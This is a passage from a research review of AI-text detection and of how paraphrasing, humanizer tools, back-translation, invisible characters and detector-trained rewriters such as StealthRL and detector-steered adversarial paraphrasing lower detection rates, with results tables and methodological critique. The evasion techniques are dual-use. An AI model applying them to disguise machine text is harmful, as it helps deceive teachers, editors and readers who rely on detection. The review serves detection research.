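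Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If the averages were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.2. The distance is zero when the two distributions of feature counts are identical. Machine texts that cluster too tightly around the human average increase it by raising the second average. Two random samples from one human collection also differ a little, so the researchers measured that difference repeatedly to get a baseline. With 600 texts in each sample, it rarely exceeded 0.0025.

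Seven open instruction-tuned models wrote conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news, and none came within the human baseline for any of them. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt sometimes helped, most of all for the smallest Llama model on stories and news, but the effect was usually minor. For conversation, one example brought that model closer to human text than two or three did. Rewording the conversation prompt in several ways changed the models' distances from human text but not their ranking. The models tended to vary less than people in every kind of text except conversation, where they varied more.

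The models in this experiment have 8 to 70 billion parameters, and all are well behind today's best. The result also covers only grammar, so text within the human baseline could still differ from human writing in vocabulary, argument or plot.

Machine-written stories tend to repeat the same plot elements. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), whose work *LLM style* summarizes, generated 20,000 stories with four models. Nearly 90% contained a name such as Elias or Mara, a setting such as a lighthouse, or a job such as clockmaker. A reader could not notice this repetition from one story about a lighthouse keeper, but a few dozen from the same source would reveal that a machine wrote them. Machine text also repeats stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large machine corpus and 870 times in a human one.

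*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when several models polished or rephrased human texts, the texts kept their meaning but became less diverse in style. Humanizers may have the same effect, since they also pass text through a model.

### What a list of signs can remove

Wikipedia's volunteer editors compiled a guide to signs of AI writing to help find undisclosed machine text in the encyclopedia. The signs include promotional language, vague attributions, inflated claims of importance and leftover chat phrases such as "I hope this helps!" No sign is conclusive, because people write this way too and models learned partly from Wikipedia. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs.

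In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen turned the guide into Humanizer, a plugin that tells Claude to avoid 24 patterns from the guide, according to *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* (Edwards, 2026). This should work well for a specific word or a closing pleasantry, which the model can recognize and leave out. Writers do the same by hand. *LLM style* describes an analysis of 4,820 reports by British psychology students, in which words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. The decline could reflect students avoiding the words or newer models using them less.

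Frequencies are harder to correct with a list. People also use participial clauses and the word "intricate", but less often than GPT-4o does, so a ban makes them too rare instead of too common. Suppose that 30% of human essays contain a certain construction and a humanizer never produces it. One essay without it is little evidence of a humanizer. But if essays by the same person were independent in this respect, ten in a row would lack it less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). To match human writing, the model would have to use each construction at the right rate, in the right contexts and with the right variation between texts, for thousands of constructions that nobody has listed.

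The rewriting can also introduce new differences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that even when models were told to make minimal edits to essays, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The loss of pronouns came with a shift from personal experience to impersonal argument, and removing a list of suspicious phrases would not reverse that shift.

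Other signs concern content. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) lists a lack of concrete detail among the main tells in Wikipedia's guide. A model can delete a vague sentence on request, but it can supply the missing detail only if it has the facts. Rewriting may also leave the structure of longer texts unchanged. StoryScope, a 2026 system described in *LLM style*, separates human from AI stories by their plots, themes and perspectives. The AI stories more often explained their themes and followed a single tidy plot. Wikipedia's guide warns editors against fixing only the signs, because this leaves the deeper problems in place and could make detection harder.

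### Detectors after a general instruction

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, tested how an instruction to sound more human affects trained classifiers. They took 200 machine answers from each of two question-and-answer datasets and had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewrite them at two strengths. The light version varied the sentences and made the tone less formal. The heavy version rewrote the light one again, with more informality and a few imperfections. Five classifiers scored all the versions, along with 200 human answers from the same dataset. The classifiers had learned from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and these are the results on that dataset:

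| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, light | AUROC, heavy | Flagged after heavy rewriting | Average score of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 87% | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 91% | 0.08 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 89% | 0.41 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 68% | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 91% | 0.23 |

Light rewriting made the texts easier to detect in nine of the ten combinations of detector and dataset. The exception was DistilBERT on HC3, where AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues report no exceptions. They suggest that detection became easier because the small rewriting model added its own patterns to those already present. On the second dataset, another possible reason is that rewriting made Mistral-7B's answers more like the ChatGPT answers the classifiers had trained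 on. Baidya and colleagues attribute the machine answers in that dataset to Mistral-7B in their description of the data, although they call all the originals ChatGPT texts elsewhere.

Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC of four of the five detectors on HC3, and all five flagged fewer texts. The paper's figures for BERT suggest that rewriting dropped the score to near 0 on roughly one text in eight and had almost no effect on the rest, although the paper interprets the result as scores moving toward the uncertain region around 0.5. After heavy rewriting, BERT flagged 87% of the texts, and the average score was 0.87. That average could result from 13% of texts dropping to 0 while the others stayed at 1, or from a drift toward the middle, for example with 26% of texts at 0.5 and the rest at 1. The average squared error on machine texts would be 0.13 in the first case and 0.065 in the second. The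 paper's published error scores imply about 0.127.

These detection rates also depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5, at which some of the classifiers flag many human answers. ELECTRA gave human texts an average score of 0.41, so its 89% detection rate is weak evidence by itself. RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.962 is more informative. It requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.72, so even the heavily rewritten answers remained far from the human answers in this test. With 200 texts of each kind, these figures have some sampling error.

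That minimum applies to one small rewriter and one set of short answers. On the second dataset, the highest AUROC after heavy rewriting was 0.899, which requires a TV of at least 0.55. A more capable model might do much better with the same instruction. Every heavily rewritten text had already been through the light stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger instruction from that of a second rewrite. AUROC may have fallen because the texts moved closer to human writing, or only because they moved away from the ChatGPT answers the classifiers were trained on.

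### Imitating a named author

An instruction can instead name one writer and include a sample to imitate. For *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) collected 991 AI answers to everyday questions and used Gemini's chat interface to rewrite each in the style of one of 55 authors, with an excerpt of that author's published work in the prompt. They scored both versions with the commercial detector from QuillBot, which also sells a paraphraser. The median score fell from 100% to 0%, and the average from 67.9% to 11.2%. About two-thirds of the rewrites scored exactly 0%.

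QuillBot had already missed many of the originals, scoring 269 of them below 20%. Among the 699 that had scored at least 50%, the average score fell from 95.1% to 12.0%, so the drop is just as large for texts that the detector originally caught.

Scores varied widely with the writer being imitated. For ten writers, including Haruki Murakami and George Monbiot, every rewrite scored 0%. For six others the average stayed above 50%, with Maria Popova highest at 73.8% and Fareed Zakaria next at 61.4%. The writers whose imitations remained detectable mostly write explanatory prose about ideas, science or policy, while those at 0% more often write personal or conversational prose. Ameen and colleagues propose that the detector treats measured explanatory prose as AI-like whoever wrote it. They could test this by scoring excerpts from the writers' own work, but they didn't score any human text.

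Some of the rewrites copied from the author's excerpt. Those that took more than a fifth of their five-word sequences from it were partly human prose, and their detector scores averaged 1.5%. But copying can't explain the whole result, because the 663 rewrites with less than 5% overlap still averaged only 15.2%, and 57% of them scored 0%. The overlap measure misses close paraphrases, so some of these rewrites may also borrow from the excerpt.

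The rewrites were also about four times as long as the originals, with a median of 428 words against 92. Many turned a short answer into an essay with a new framing. More text normally gives a detector more evidence, and length had almost no correlation with the rewrites' scores. But Ameen and colleagues didn't measure whether the rewrites preserved the answers' meaning, so some of the fall in scores could come from replacing the content. That wouldn't help a user who needs the original answer in different words.

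The study made no comparison with a plain request to sound human or with a sample from an anonymous writer, so it can't show that imitating a particular author achieved more than any rewrite by Gemini would have. The researchers also changed the prompt during the work and used more than one version for 18 authors, so some differences between authors may be due to the prompts.

The results are even less informative about the distribution of the rewrites. They don't include scores for human texts, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, which is needed to find a minimum TV like the one for RoBERTa. A low score doesn't set a maximum TV either.

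Models do less well when their text is compared directly with that of the writers they imitate. In a 2025 study by Kirilloff and colleagues, which *LLM style* summarizes, GPT-4 imitated ten well-known nineteenth-century writers. A classifier easily told its paragraphs from the real ones, partly because they overused features that seem literary, including long and complex sentences. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate individual reviewers. On a map that places similar texts close together, each model's imitations formed a separate cluster, although some models produced a wider range of styles than others. The mapping method, t-SNE, can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the map is better evidence that each model's reviews shared recognizable traits than of how far they were from human ones.

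## Ordinary paraphrasing tested on research detectors

An ordinary paraphraser rewords text without using a detector's scores, unlike rewriters trained on them. Experiments in 2023 suggested that ordinary paraphrasing was enough to defeat most detectors. By 2026, researchers using the same paraphraser found that it often made machine text easier to detect. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two groups ran their tests.

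### DIPPER and the first evasion results

To train DIPPER, Krishna, Song and colleagues made 6.3 million pairs of passages with the same content in different words (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). The pairs came from an existing dataset that matches different English translations of the same foreign novels paragraph by paragraph.

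They then had three language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2 XL fell from 70.3% to 28.7% with the mildest paraphrasing and to 4.6% with the strongest. 94% of the strongest paraphrases were closer in meaning to their originals than human paraphrases are on average, according to an automatic measure.

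The other detectors had lower detection rates to begin with. GPTZero, which still relied on perplexity, caught 13.9% of the GPT-2 texts before the strongest paraphrasing and 1.2% after it. A classifier that OpenAI withdrew that July caught 21.6% before and 14.8% after. RankGen, a program that scores how well a passage continues its prompt, flagged more of the paraphrases (28.5%) than of the originals (13.5%). Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations.

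On text from GPT-3.5, the strongest of the three generators, DetectGPT caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate, even before paraphrasing. The researchers therefore reported its results at a 20% false-positive rate, where it flagged 26.5% of the originals and 4.5% of the paraphrases. It flagged human texts more than four times as often as paraphrased machine texts, so the paraphrases still differed from human writing on DetectGPT's measure, but they tended to score as less machine-like.

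DIPPER soon became a standard test for detectors. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) included it among 11 alterations in a benchmark of more than six million machine texts from 11 generators, covering eight kinds of writing. The paper tested 12 detectors, each set to flag 5% of human texts. Even on unaltered text, detection rates depended heavily on the generator. Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts and 91.9% of GPT-4's, but only 45.2% of the base model MPT-30B's. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts and 24.8% of MPT-30B's. A generation setting that discourages repeated words lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

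### Repeated paraphrasing

Sadasivan and colleagues tested whether more rounds of paraphrasing would help. In one experiment, Llama-2-13B wrote news text and the smaller Llama-2-7B paraphrased it five times, starting each round from the previous version. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Detector | Original | One round | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99% | 65% | 54% | 48% |
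| DetectGPT | 61% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier | 65% | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| MAGE classifier | 46% | 41% | 40% | 42% |

The likelihood-based detectors lost far more performance than the trained classifiers, and at least two-thirds of their loss came in the first round. This fits Ponde and colleagues' theory that repeated rewriting brings a text closer to what the rewriter tends to produce, with smaller changes each time. Repetition mattered more for a watermark, whose detection rate fell from 99.8% to 80.7% after one round of DIPPER and below 20% after five.

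The extra rounds also made the paraphrases somewhat less faithful to the originals. Crowd workers compared paraphrases of 20 passages with the originals and gave 92% of Llama-2's first-round paraphrases one of the top two ratings for preserving content, compared with 80% of its fifth-round ones. For DIPPER, the share fell from 70% to 61%. The second-highest rating allows some factual details to differ, so a student or journalist would have to check the result.

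*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) repeated the test with a newer generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the openings of human sentences, and a mixture of DIPPER, Gemini and a Llama model paraphrased the completions up to three times. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, had an AUROC of 0.793 on the original completions and 0.797 after three rounds of paraphrasing. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.579 to 0.428, and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.665 to 0.568.

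RADAR did no worse after paraphrasing, and the other two detectors were weak to begin with, though the paper describes these results as a catastrophic failure of detectors. Most of the texts are single sentences, which give any detector little evidence. Even RADAR caught only about 6% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, both before and after paraphrasing. All 11 detectors in the study performed close to chance at separating text paraphrased once from text paraphrased three times, as expected if the first round has most of the effect.

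### Text that goes past the human range

If paraphrasing made machine text match human text, every detector's AUROC would move to 0.5. In another of Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, a small paraphraser based on the T5 model reworded GPT-2's news articles sentence by sentence, with these results:

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.976 | 0.587 |
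| Log-likelihood | 0.879 | 0.171 |
| Entropy | 0.617 | 0.916 |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier | 1.000 | 0.995 |

DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.171 means that the scoring model usually assigned lower probability to the paraphrases than to human articles. A detector that flagged improbable text instead of probable text would have had an AUROC of 0.829, so the paraphraser was further from success than DetectGPT's result alone would suggest. The entropy detector, which measures how uncertain the scoring model's predictions of each next word are, performed well on the paraphrases despite performing poorly on the originals.

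The RoBERTa classifier still caught 92.5% of the paraphrases at a 1% false-positive rate, so the total variation distance (TV) between these paraphrases and the human articles must be at least 0.91. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that trained detectors did well partly because they had seen the same human articles in training. If so, the distance from new articles could be smaller. On text from another generator, OPT-1.3B, paraphrasing reduced the classifier's detection rate from 96% to 48%.

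### Altering human text as well

All these experiments compared paraphrased machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi instead applied every alteration to both. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from RAID, each with 11 altered versions, and the same number of each from a second corpus, DetectRL, with seven altered versions per text. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate, then kept that threshold for every later test.

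Their nine detectors include three versions of Fast-DetectGPT with different scoring models. Lastde follows the probabilities of successive words as a time series, and log-rank uses each word's position in the model's list of predictions. These are the results for DIPPER on RAID:

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Detection, original | Detection, paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
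|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% | 7% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% | 0% |
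| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% | 7% |

When DIPPER paraphrased only the machine texts, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer texts at the fixed threshold. When it paraphrased the human texts too, every AUROC was lower than on the originals.

Shill and Nandi attribute this to the paraphraser's own signature. DIPPER is itself a language model, and its output has a typical range of scores whatever text goes in. RAID contains many texts from base models, which Binoculars often ranks as human, and DIPPER probably raises their scores. It also seems to lower the scores of the most obvious machine texts, pushing some below the strict threshold. With more uniform scores, machine texts rank above most human texts more consistently, but fewer exceed the threshold.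 Human texts paraphrased by DIPPER acquire the same signature, which is why Binoculars flags 14% of them instead of 1%.

On DetectRL, whose machine texts all come from chat-era models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, DIPPER was even less useful for evading detection. AUROC rose at least slightly for all nine detectors. The detection rate rose for five, including Binoculars (from 73% to 78%) and RADAR (from 41% to 55%), and fell for only three. The paper's summary that DIPPER lowers detection for all nine detectors is therefore true only for RAID.

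Shill and Nandi conclude that the gains in AUROC aren't real, because they disappear when the human texts are altered too. That is right if the detector is meant to identify who wrote the original. But a teacher who receives a humanized essay usually compares it with ordinary student writing, and in that comparison the gain is real because the paraphraser leaves detectable traces. Binoculars' detection rate of 68% on RAID implies a TV of at least 0.67 between DIPPER's versions of the machine texts and unaltered human texts. However, a detector that relies on these traces can also flag people who put their own writing through a paraphraser.

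*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) raises the same concern about one-sided tests. Its method, which identifies a model's text from the model's internal activations, became less accurate when DIPPER paraphrased the human texts as well as the machine ones.

Shill and Nandi's paper reports that detectors flagged up to 100% of altered human texts, but the cause was inserted invisible characters, not paraphrasing. These characters change the tokens a detector receives without changing how the text looks. With them inserted, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts in DetectRL, and log-likelihood flagged 98% of those in RAID. Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate on ordinary text with a pair of Falcon models than with GPT-Neo, but the Falcon version flagged 99.9% of the human texts with invisible characters in RAID, compared with 2% for the GPT-Neo version. Removing the characters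 before scoring restored every detector's normal performance, but no such cleaning can reverse a change of wording.

### Swapping words and translating back

Synonym substitution changes individual words and leaves the sentences otherwise intact. The version in RAID replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical text, and it preserved meaning somewhat better than DIPPER did. Its effect differed sharply between likelihood detectors and trained classifiers:

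| Detector | Change in AUROC | Detection, original | Detection, after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | −0.181 | 74% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −0.245 | 69% | 22% |
| Lastde | −0.290 | 41% | 9% |
| RADAR | −0.008 | 24% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | −0.028 | 23% | 17% |

A synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces, so substituting synonyms in machine text removes the evidence that likelihood detectors use. Substitution also makes human text less probable, but the drop is smaller because the original words were less predictable. Shill and Nandi suggest that trained classifiers rely on features of vocabulary and style that remain after substitution.

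Rewriting can still weaken trained classifiers. RADAR lost a third of its detections at the fixed threshold, although its AUROC barely changed. On DetectRL, which has its own word-level alterations, RoBERTa's detection rate fell from 17% to 2% and its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.69.

Translating texts into another language and back made the detectors' results diverge even more. On DetectRL, it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9% and its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.60. RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, which requires a TV of at least 0.70 between the translated machine texts and the human ones. Testing only Binoculars would have made the translated texts seem almost indistinguishable from human text.

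RADAR was detecting translation more than machine authorship, though. When the human texts were translated too, it flagged 37% of them and its AUROC fell to 0.55. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.25 when only the machine texts were translated, meaning it usually scored them as more human than the human texts. When both were translated, its AUROC rose to 0.85, close to the 0.91 on the originals. Translation had shifted the probabilities of both kinds of text but left most of the difference between them.

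Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found a similar weakness in Binoculars when they rewrote machine text with GPTinf, a commercial humanizer whose maker says it rewords text and varies the sentence structure. Binoculars' F1, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.750 to 0.553. A RoBERTa classifier's F1 fell from 0.759 to 0.659, although the paper's discussion says it hardly declined. The F1 of a simple classifier that used five features, such as word length and punctuation, fell by only 0.053. Combining all three methods gave the best score before rewriting, 0.806. After rewriting, the combination scored 0.672, the highest of any combination that included Binoculars.

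The rewritten set contained only 201 machine texts, which the researchers mixed with 201 unaltered human texts. The earlier scores seem to come from the much larger original test set, so the two samples may differ in ways other than the rewriting. The result is still consistent with the tests of synonyms and back-translation, where the changes harmed Binoculars more than a trained classifier.

### What remains of the generator

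A paraphraser can add its own statistical patterns to a text without removing those of the model that generated it. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) looked for a model's "fingerprint" in short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech. A simple classifier using these sequences could separate human text from machine text and often identify which model wrote the machine text. Changing the subject matter reduced the classifier's performance only slightly, but it missed many more machine texts from models absent from its training data.

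DIPPER weakened the fingerprint considerably. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.761, and a version using a neural network's representation of the text fell from 0.992 to 0.848. GPTZero, which did badly on the original texts, improved from 0.407 to 0.637. DIPPER paraphrased only the machine texts, so the scores may reflect traces it added as well as those it left behind, and they can't be used to separate the two.

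Paraphrasing both the human and the machine texts removes that ambiguity, because every text then carries the paraphraser's signature. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.81 on RAID in this test, so much of the difference between the human and machine originals remained after DIPPER paraphrased them. Shill and Nandi found the same when they tried paraphrasing as a defense, hoping that a fresh rewrite would undo an attempt at evasion. They made five new paraphrases of each of 100 human and 100 machine texts. Scoring the paraphrases instead of the originals lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, so the defense failed, but the original authorship still affected the scores.

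In that experiment, paraphrasing lowered the machine texts' average score from 4.56 to −0.50, slightly below the unaltered human texts' average of −0.24. In RAID, by contrast, Fast-DetectGPT could more easily rank machine text above human text after DIPPER had paraphrased it. Whether paraphrasing moves scores toward the human or the machine side therefore depends on the paraphraser and on what the detector measures.

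In PADBen, most detectors did little better than guessing when both the human and the machine sentences had gone through a paraphraser. RADAR did best, with an AUROC of 0.63. A sentence may be too short for a fingerprint to survive rewriting, whereas McGovern and colleagues used texts of about 300 to 500 words.

McGovern and colleagues also found that chat models were easier to detect than base models, even though the frequencies with which they used each part of speech were slightly closer to those of people. So a rewriter that corrected those frequencies would not necessarily make its output harder to detect. The researchers tried to remove the fingerprints through further training, but the results were inconclusive.

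### Why the studies disagree

A test that paraphrases only the machine text can't show whether a detector is detecting the generator or the paraphraser. The distinction reverses the conclusion about RADAR, which detected back-translated machine texts well but could hardly tell them from back-translated human texts.

Some evaluations also choose a new threshold after each alteration. DetectRL recalculated its threshold for every condition, choosing the one with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If an alteration raises the scores of human texts, the new threshold can rise too and keep the recorded false-positive rate low. A school can't make that adjustment, because it doesn't know which students used a paraphraser. With a threshold set on ordinary writing, Fast-DetectGPT would flag one in five human texts that had been paraphrased with DIPPER.

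The choice of metric can change whether a result looks like success or failure. AUROC and the detection rate moved in opposite directions for Binoculars on RAID. F1 has a different problem, because a program that flags everything scores 0.667 if half the texts are machine-made. Binoculars scored lower than that on GPTinf's output (0.553), and so did GPTZero on DIPPER's output (0.637). GPTZero's result looks like an improvement only because its original score was so low.

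The same paraphraser can also weaken some detectors more than others. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) applied DIPPER to text from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that the researchers had trained to be easy to detect. The largest fall in AUROC was from 0.996 to 0.944 for the detector FakeSpotAI and from 0.954 to 0.849 for MAGE. The paraphrased texts also did worse at their original tasks, such as answering an exam question or summarizing news.

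The choice of generator can affect a detector's accuracy more than altering the text does. Shill and Nandi compared 22 combinations of generator and sampling method on unaltered RAID text. Binoculars' AUROC ranged from 0.430 to 1.000, a gap three times as large as its drop from synonym substitution, the alteration that reduced it most. A detector may therefore look strong in a study that uses only chat models and weak in one that includes many base models, even before any paraphrasing.

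Results on older chat models also do not necessarily apply to current ones. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on text from five 2025 and 2026 models, covering news, stories, encyclopedia text and answers to questions. Before any rewriting, Binoculars averaged an AUROC of only 0.599 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.588. They ran both detectors with a small Qwen scoring model, which may partly explain the poor results.

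The detectors did much worse when the generator had received a specific instruction than when it had simply continued a passage. The instruction hardly changed the text's log-perplexity but lowered its log-cross-perplexity, the denominator of the Binoculars score, so the score rose toward the human range. Paraphrasing can do little more to help such text evade detection.

A detector built by Wang and colleagues could still detect the texts, with an average AUROC of 0.871. It measures how sharply the scoring model's uncertainty rises and falls from one token to the next, relative to its average uncertainty. After a T5 model paraphrased one generator's output, this detector still had the highest AUROC of those they compared, although Wang and colleagues, too, left the human texts unaltered.

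## Rewriters trained to pass as human

Ordinary paraphrasers such as DIPPER reword a text without a target, so how closely the result resembles human writing depends on the paraphraser's own style. Some researchers have instead built rewriters to get a low detector score, match one person's style, or match human writing in general. Training improves only what it measures, so a rewriter can learn to get low detector scores while its text becomes less like human writing in other ways.

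### Aiming for a low detector score

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, used a detector to steer a paraphraser without training either of them. An instruction-tuned Llama model rewrites a text and proposes several likely tokens at each position. The detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program keeps the one that looks most human. The researchers took 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from MAGE, a benchmark that also comes with its own detector. These are the results when OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier did the steering, with detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate:

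| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, plain paraphrase | AUROC, steered | Detection, original | Detection, plain paraphrase | Detection, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.147 | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.745 | 0.762 | 0.323 | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| GLTR | 0.726 | 0.782 | 0.400 | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.666 | 0.873 | 0.338 | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
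| RADAR | 0.767 | 0.881 | 0.768 | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| MAGE | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.769 | 77% | 62% | 14% |

GLTR is an older program that checks how highly a language model ranks each word. Cheng and colleagues also tested two watermarks, and across all eight methods the average detection rate fell from 47% to 8%. The paper's main figure, a reduction of 87.88%, is the average of the relative drops, so RADAR's fall from 12% to 4% contributes almost as much as MAGE's fall from 77% to 14%. Four of the six detectors in the table caught fewer than a fifth of the texts before any rewriting.

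Using one detector to guide the rewriting reduced detection by all the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn roughly the same patterns in human writing, so text that passes one should pass the rest. The detection rates fit this explanation, but the AUROCs are well above 0.5 for some detectors and well below it for others. The large RoBERTa classifier rated the rewrite more human than the human text in 85% of pairings, while RADAR and MAGE rated it more machine-like in 77%. RADAR's AUROC was the same as on the original machine text.

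Rearranging Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on the AUROC gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV):

*TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))*

Reversing the large RoBERTa classifier's verdicts gives an AUROC of 0.853, so the total variation distance between the steered paraphrases and the human texts must be at least 0.46.

The steered paraphrases look closer to human text on average perplexity. The human texts averaged 15.0, the plain paraphrases 9.3 and the steered ones 14.3. But the original machine texts already averaged 14.9, so a match on this measure means little. The steered paraphrases also varied less than the human texts, with a standard deviation of 5.0 compared with 7.7.

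Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the paraphrases for quality, and it gave the steered ones about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for the plain ones. These scores may have been too high. In one original, an upgrade to a cable internet standard was available only "for initial support." The steered version changed this to a limit on access to certain channels, and GPT-4o still gave it 5 out of 5.

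Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained the rewriter itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that get a high reward. A small Qwen model paraphrased machine texts. Most of its reward came from low scores on Fast-DetectGPT and a RoBERTa classifier, and a much smaller part came from staying close to the original meaning. The model learned to pass the two detectors without seeing any human text during this training.

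Ranganath and Ramesh kept Binoculars and the MAGE detector out of training to see whether the result would carry over. They tested all four on about 15,000 human and 15,000 machine texts:

| Detector | Used in training | AUROC, original | AUROC, StealthRL | Detection, original | Detection, StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | yes | 0.661 | 0.089 | 39% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | yes | 0.806 | 0.691 | 20% | 0.2% |
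| Binoculars | no | 0.705 | 0.055 | 37% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | no | 0.983 | 0.891 | 84% | 9% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the rewriting reduced the average detection rate from 45% to 2.4%, while plain paraphrasing reduced it only to 28%. The paper describes Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars as close to random chance after the rewriting, but Binoculars' AUROC of 0.055 is far from the chance value of 0.5. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUROC of 0.945, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.67 between the human and rewritten text distributions.

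StealthRL made the text so much less predictable that it went past the human range. Average perplexity under GPT-2 rose from 27 to 149, about the same as for machine text in which another program had replaced letters with look-alike characters (146). A likelihood detector could therefore catch much of StealthRL's output by adding a second threshold to flag text with very high perplexity, but this would risk falsely flagging people who write in unusual styles.

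The success against Binoculars is less surprising given that Ranganath and Ramesh ran it with two GPT-2 models and that, like Fast-DetectGPT, it measures how predictable a text is. A rewriter that learns to defeat one of these detectors is likely to defeat the other. The MAGE detector, by contrast, is a trained classifier, and its AUROC stayed at 0.891 even though it caught few texts at the strict threshold.

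The rewriting also damaged the texts considerably. An automatic test checked whether the original and the paraphrase each implied the other, and the average score was 0.32 for StealthRL and 0.97 for plain paraphrases. GPT-5-nano rated the quality of StealthRL's output at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. The examples printed in the paper are fluent and mostly accurate, so they are probably better than the typical output. Ranganath and Ramesh present StealthRL as a stress test for detectors and acknowledge that it doesn't match an ordinary paraphraser in quality.

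They also tried a weaker version of Cheng and colleagues' method, in which RoBERTa chose among four finished paraphrases instead of steering each token. The average detection rate was 22%, not far below the 28% for plain paraphrasing, and quality was almost unchanged.

StealthRL's success didn't extend to commercial detectors. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran the published model on 256 machine texts and scored the results with GPTZero and Pangram. Neither StealthRL nor a plain request to paraphrase produced a useful combination of human-looking scores and preserved meaning on either detector. Of the earlier methods it tested, only DIPPER had a worthwhile effect.

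This is probably because StealthRL learned to remove evidence that these products don't rely on. Epoch AI, a research institute that has tested commercial detectors, describes Pangram as a classifier that doesn't use perplexity, and GPTZero no longer relies on it either. Xu and colleagues' tests would have cost about $11,000 at list prices, but the two companies gave them free access. The cost may help explain why so many studies use only research detectors, which are free.

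### Aiming for one person's style

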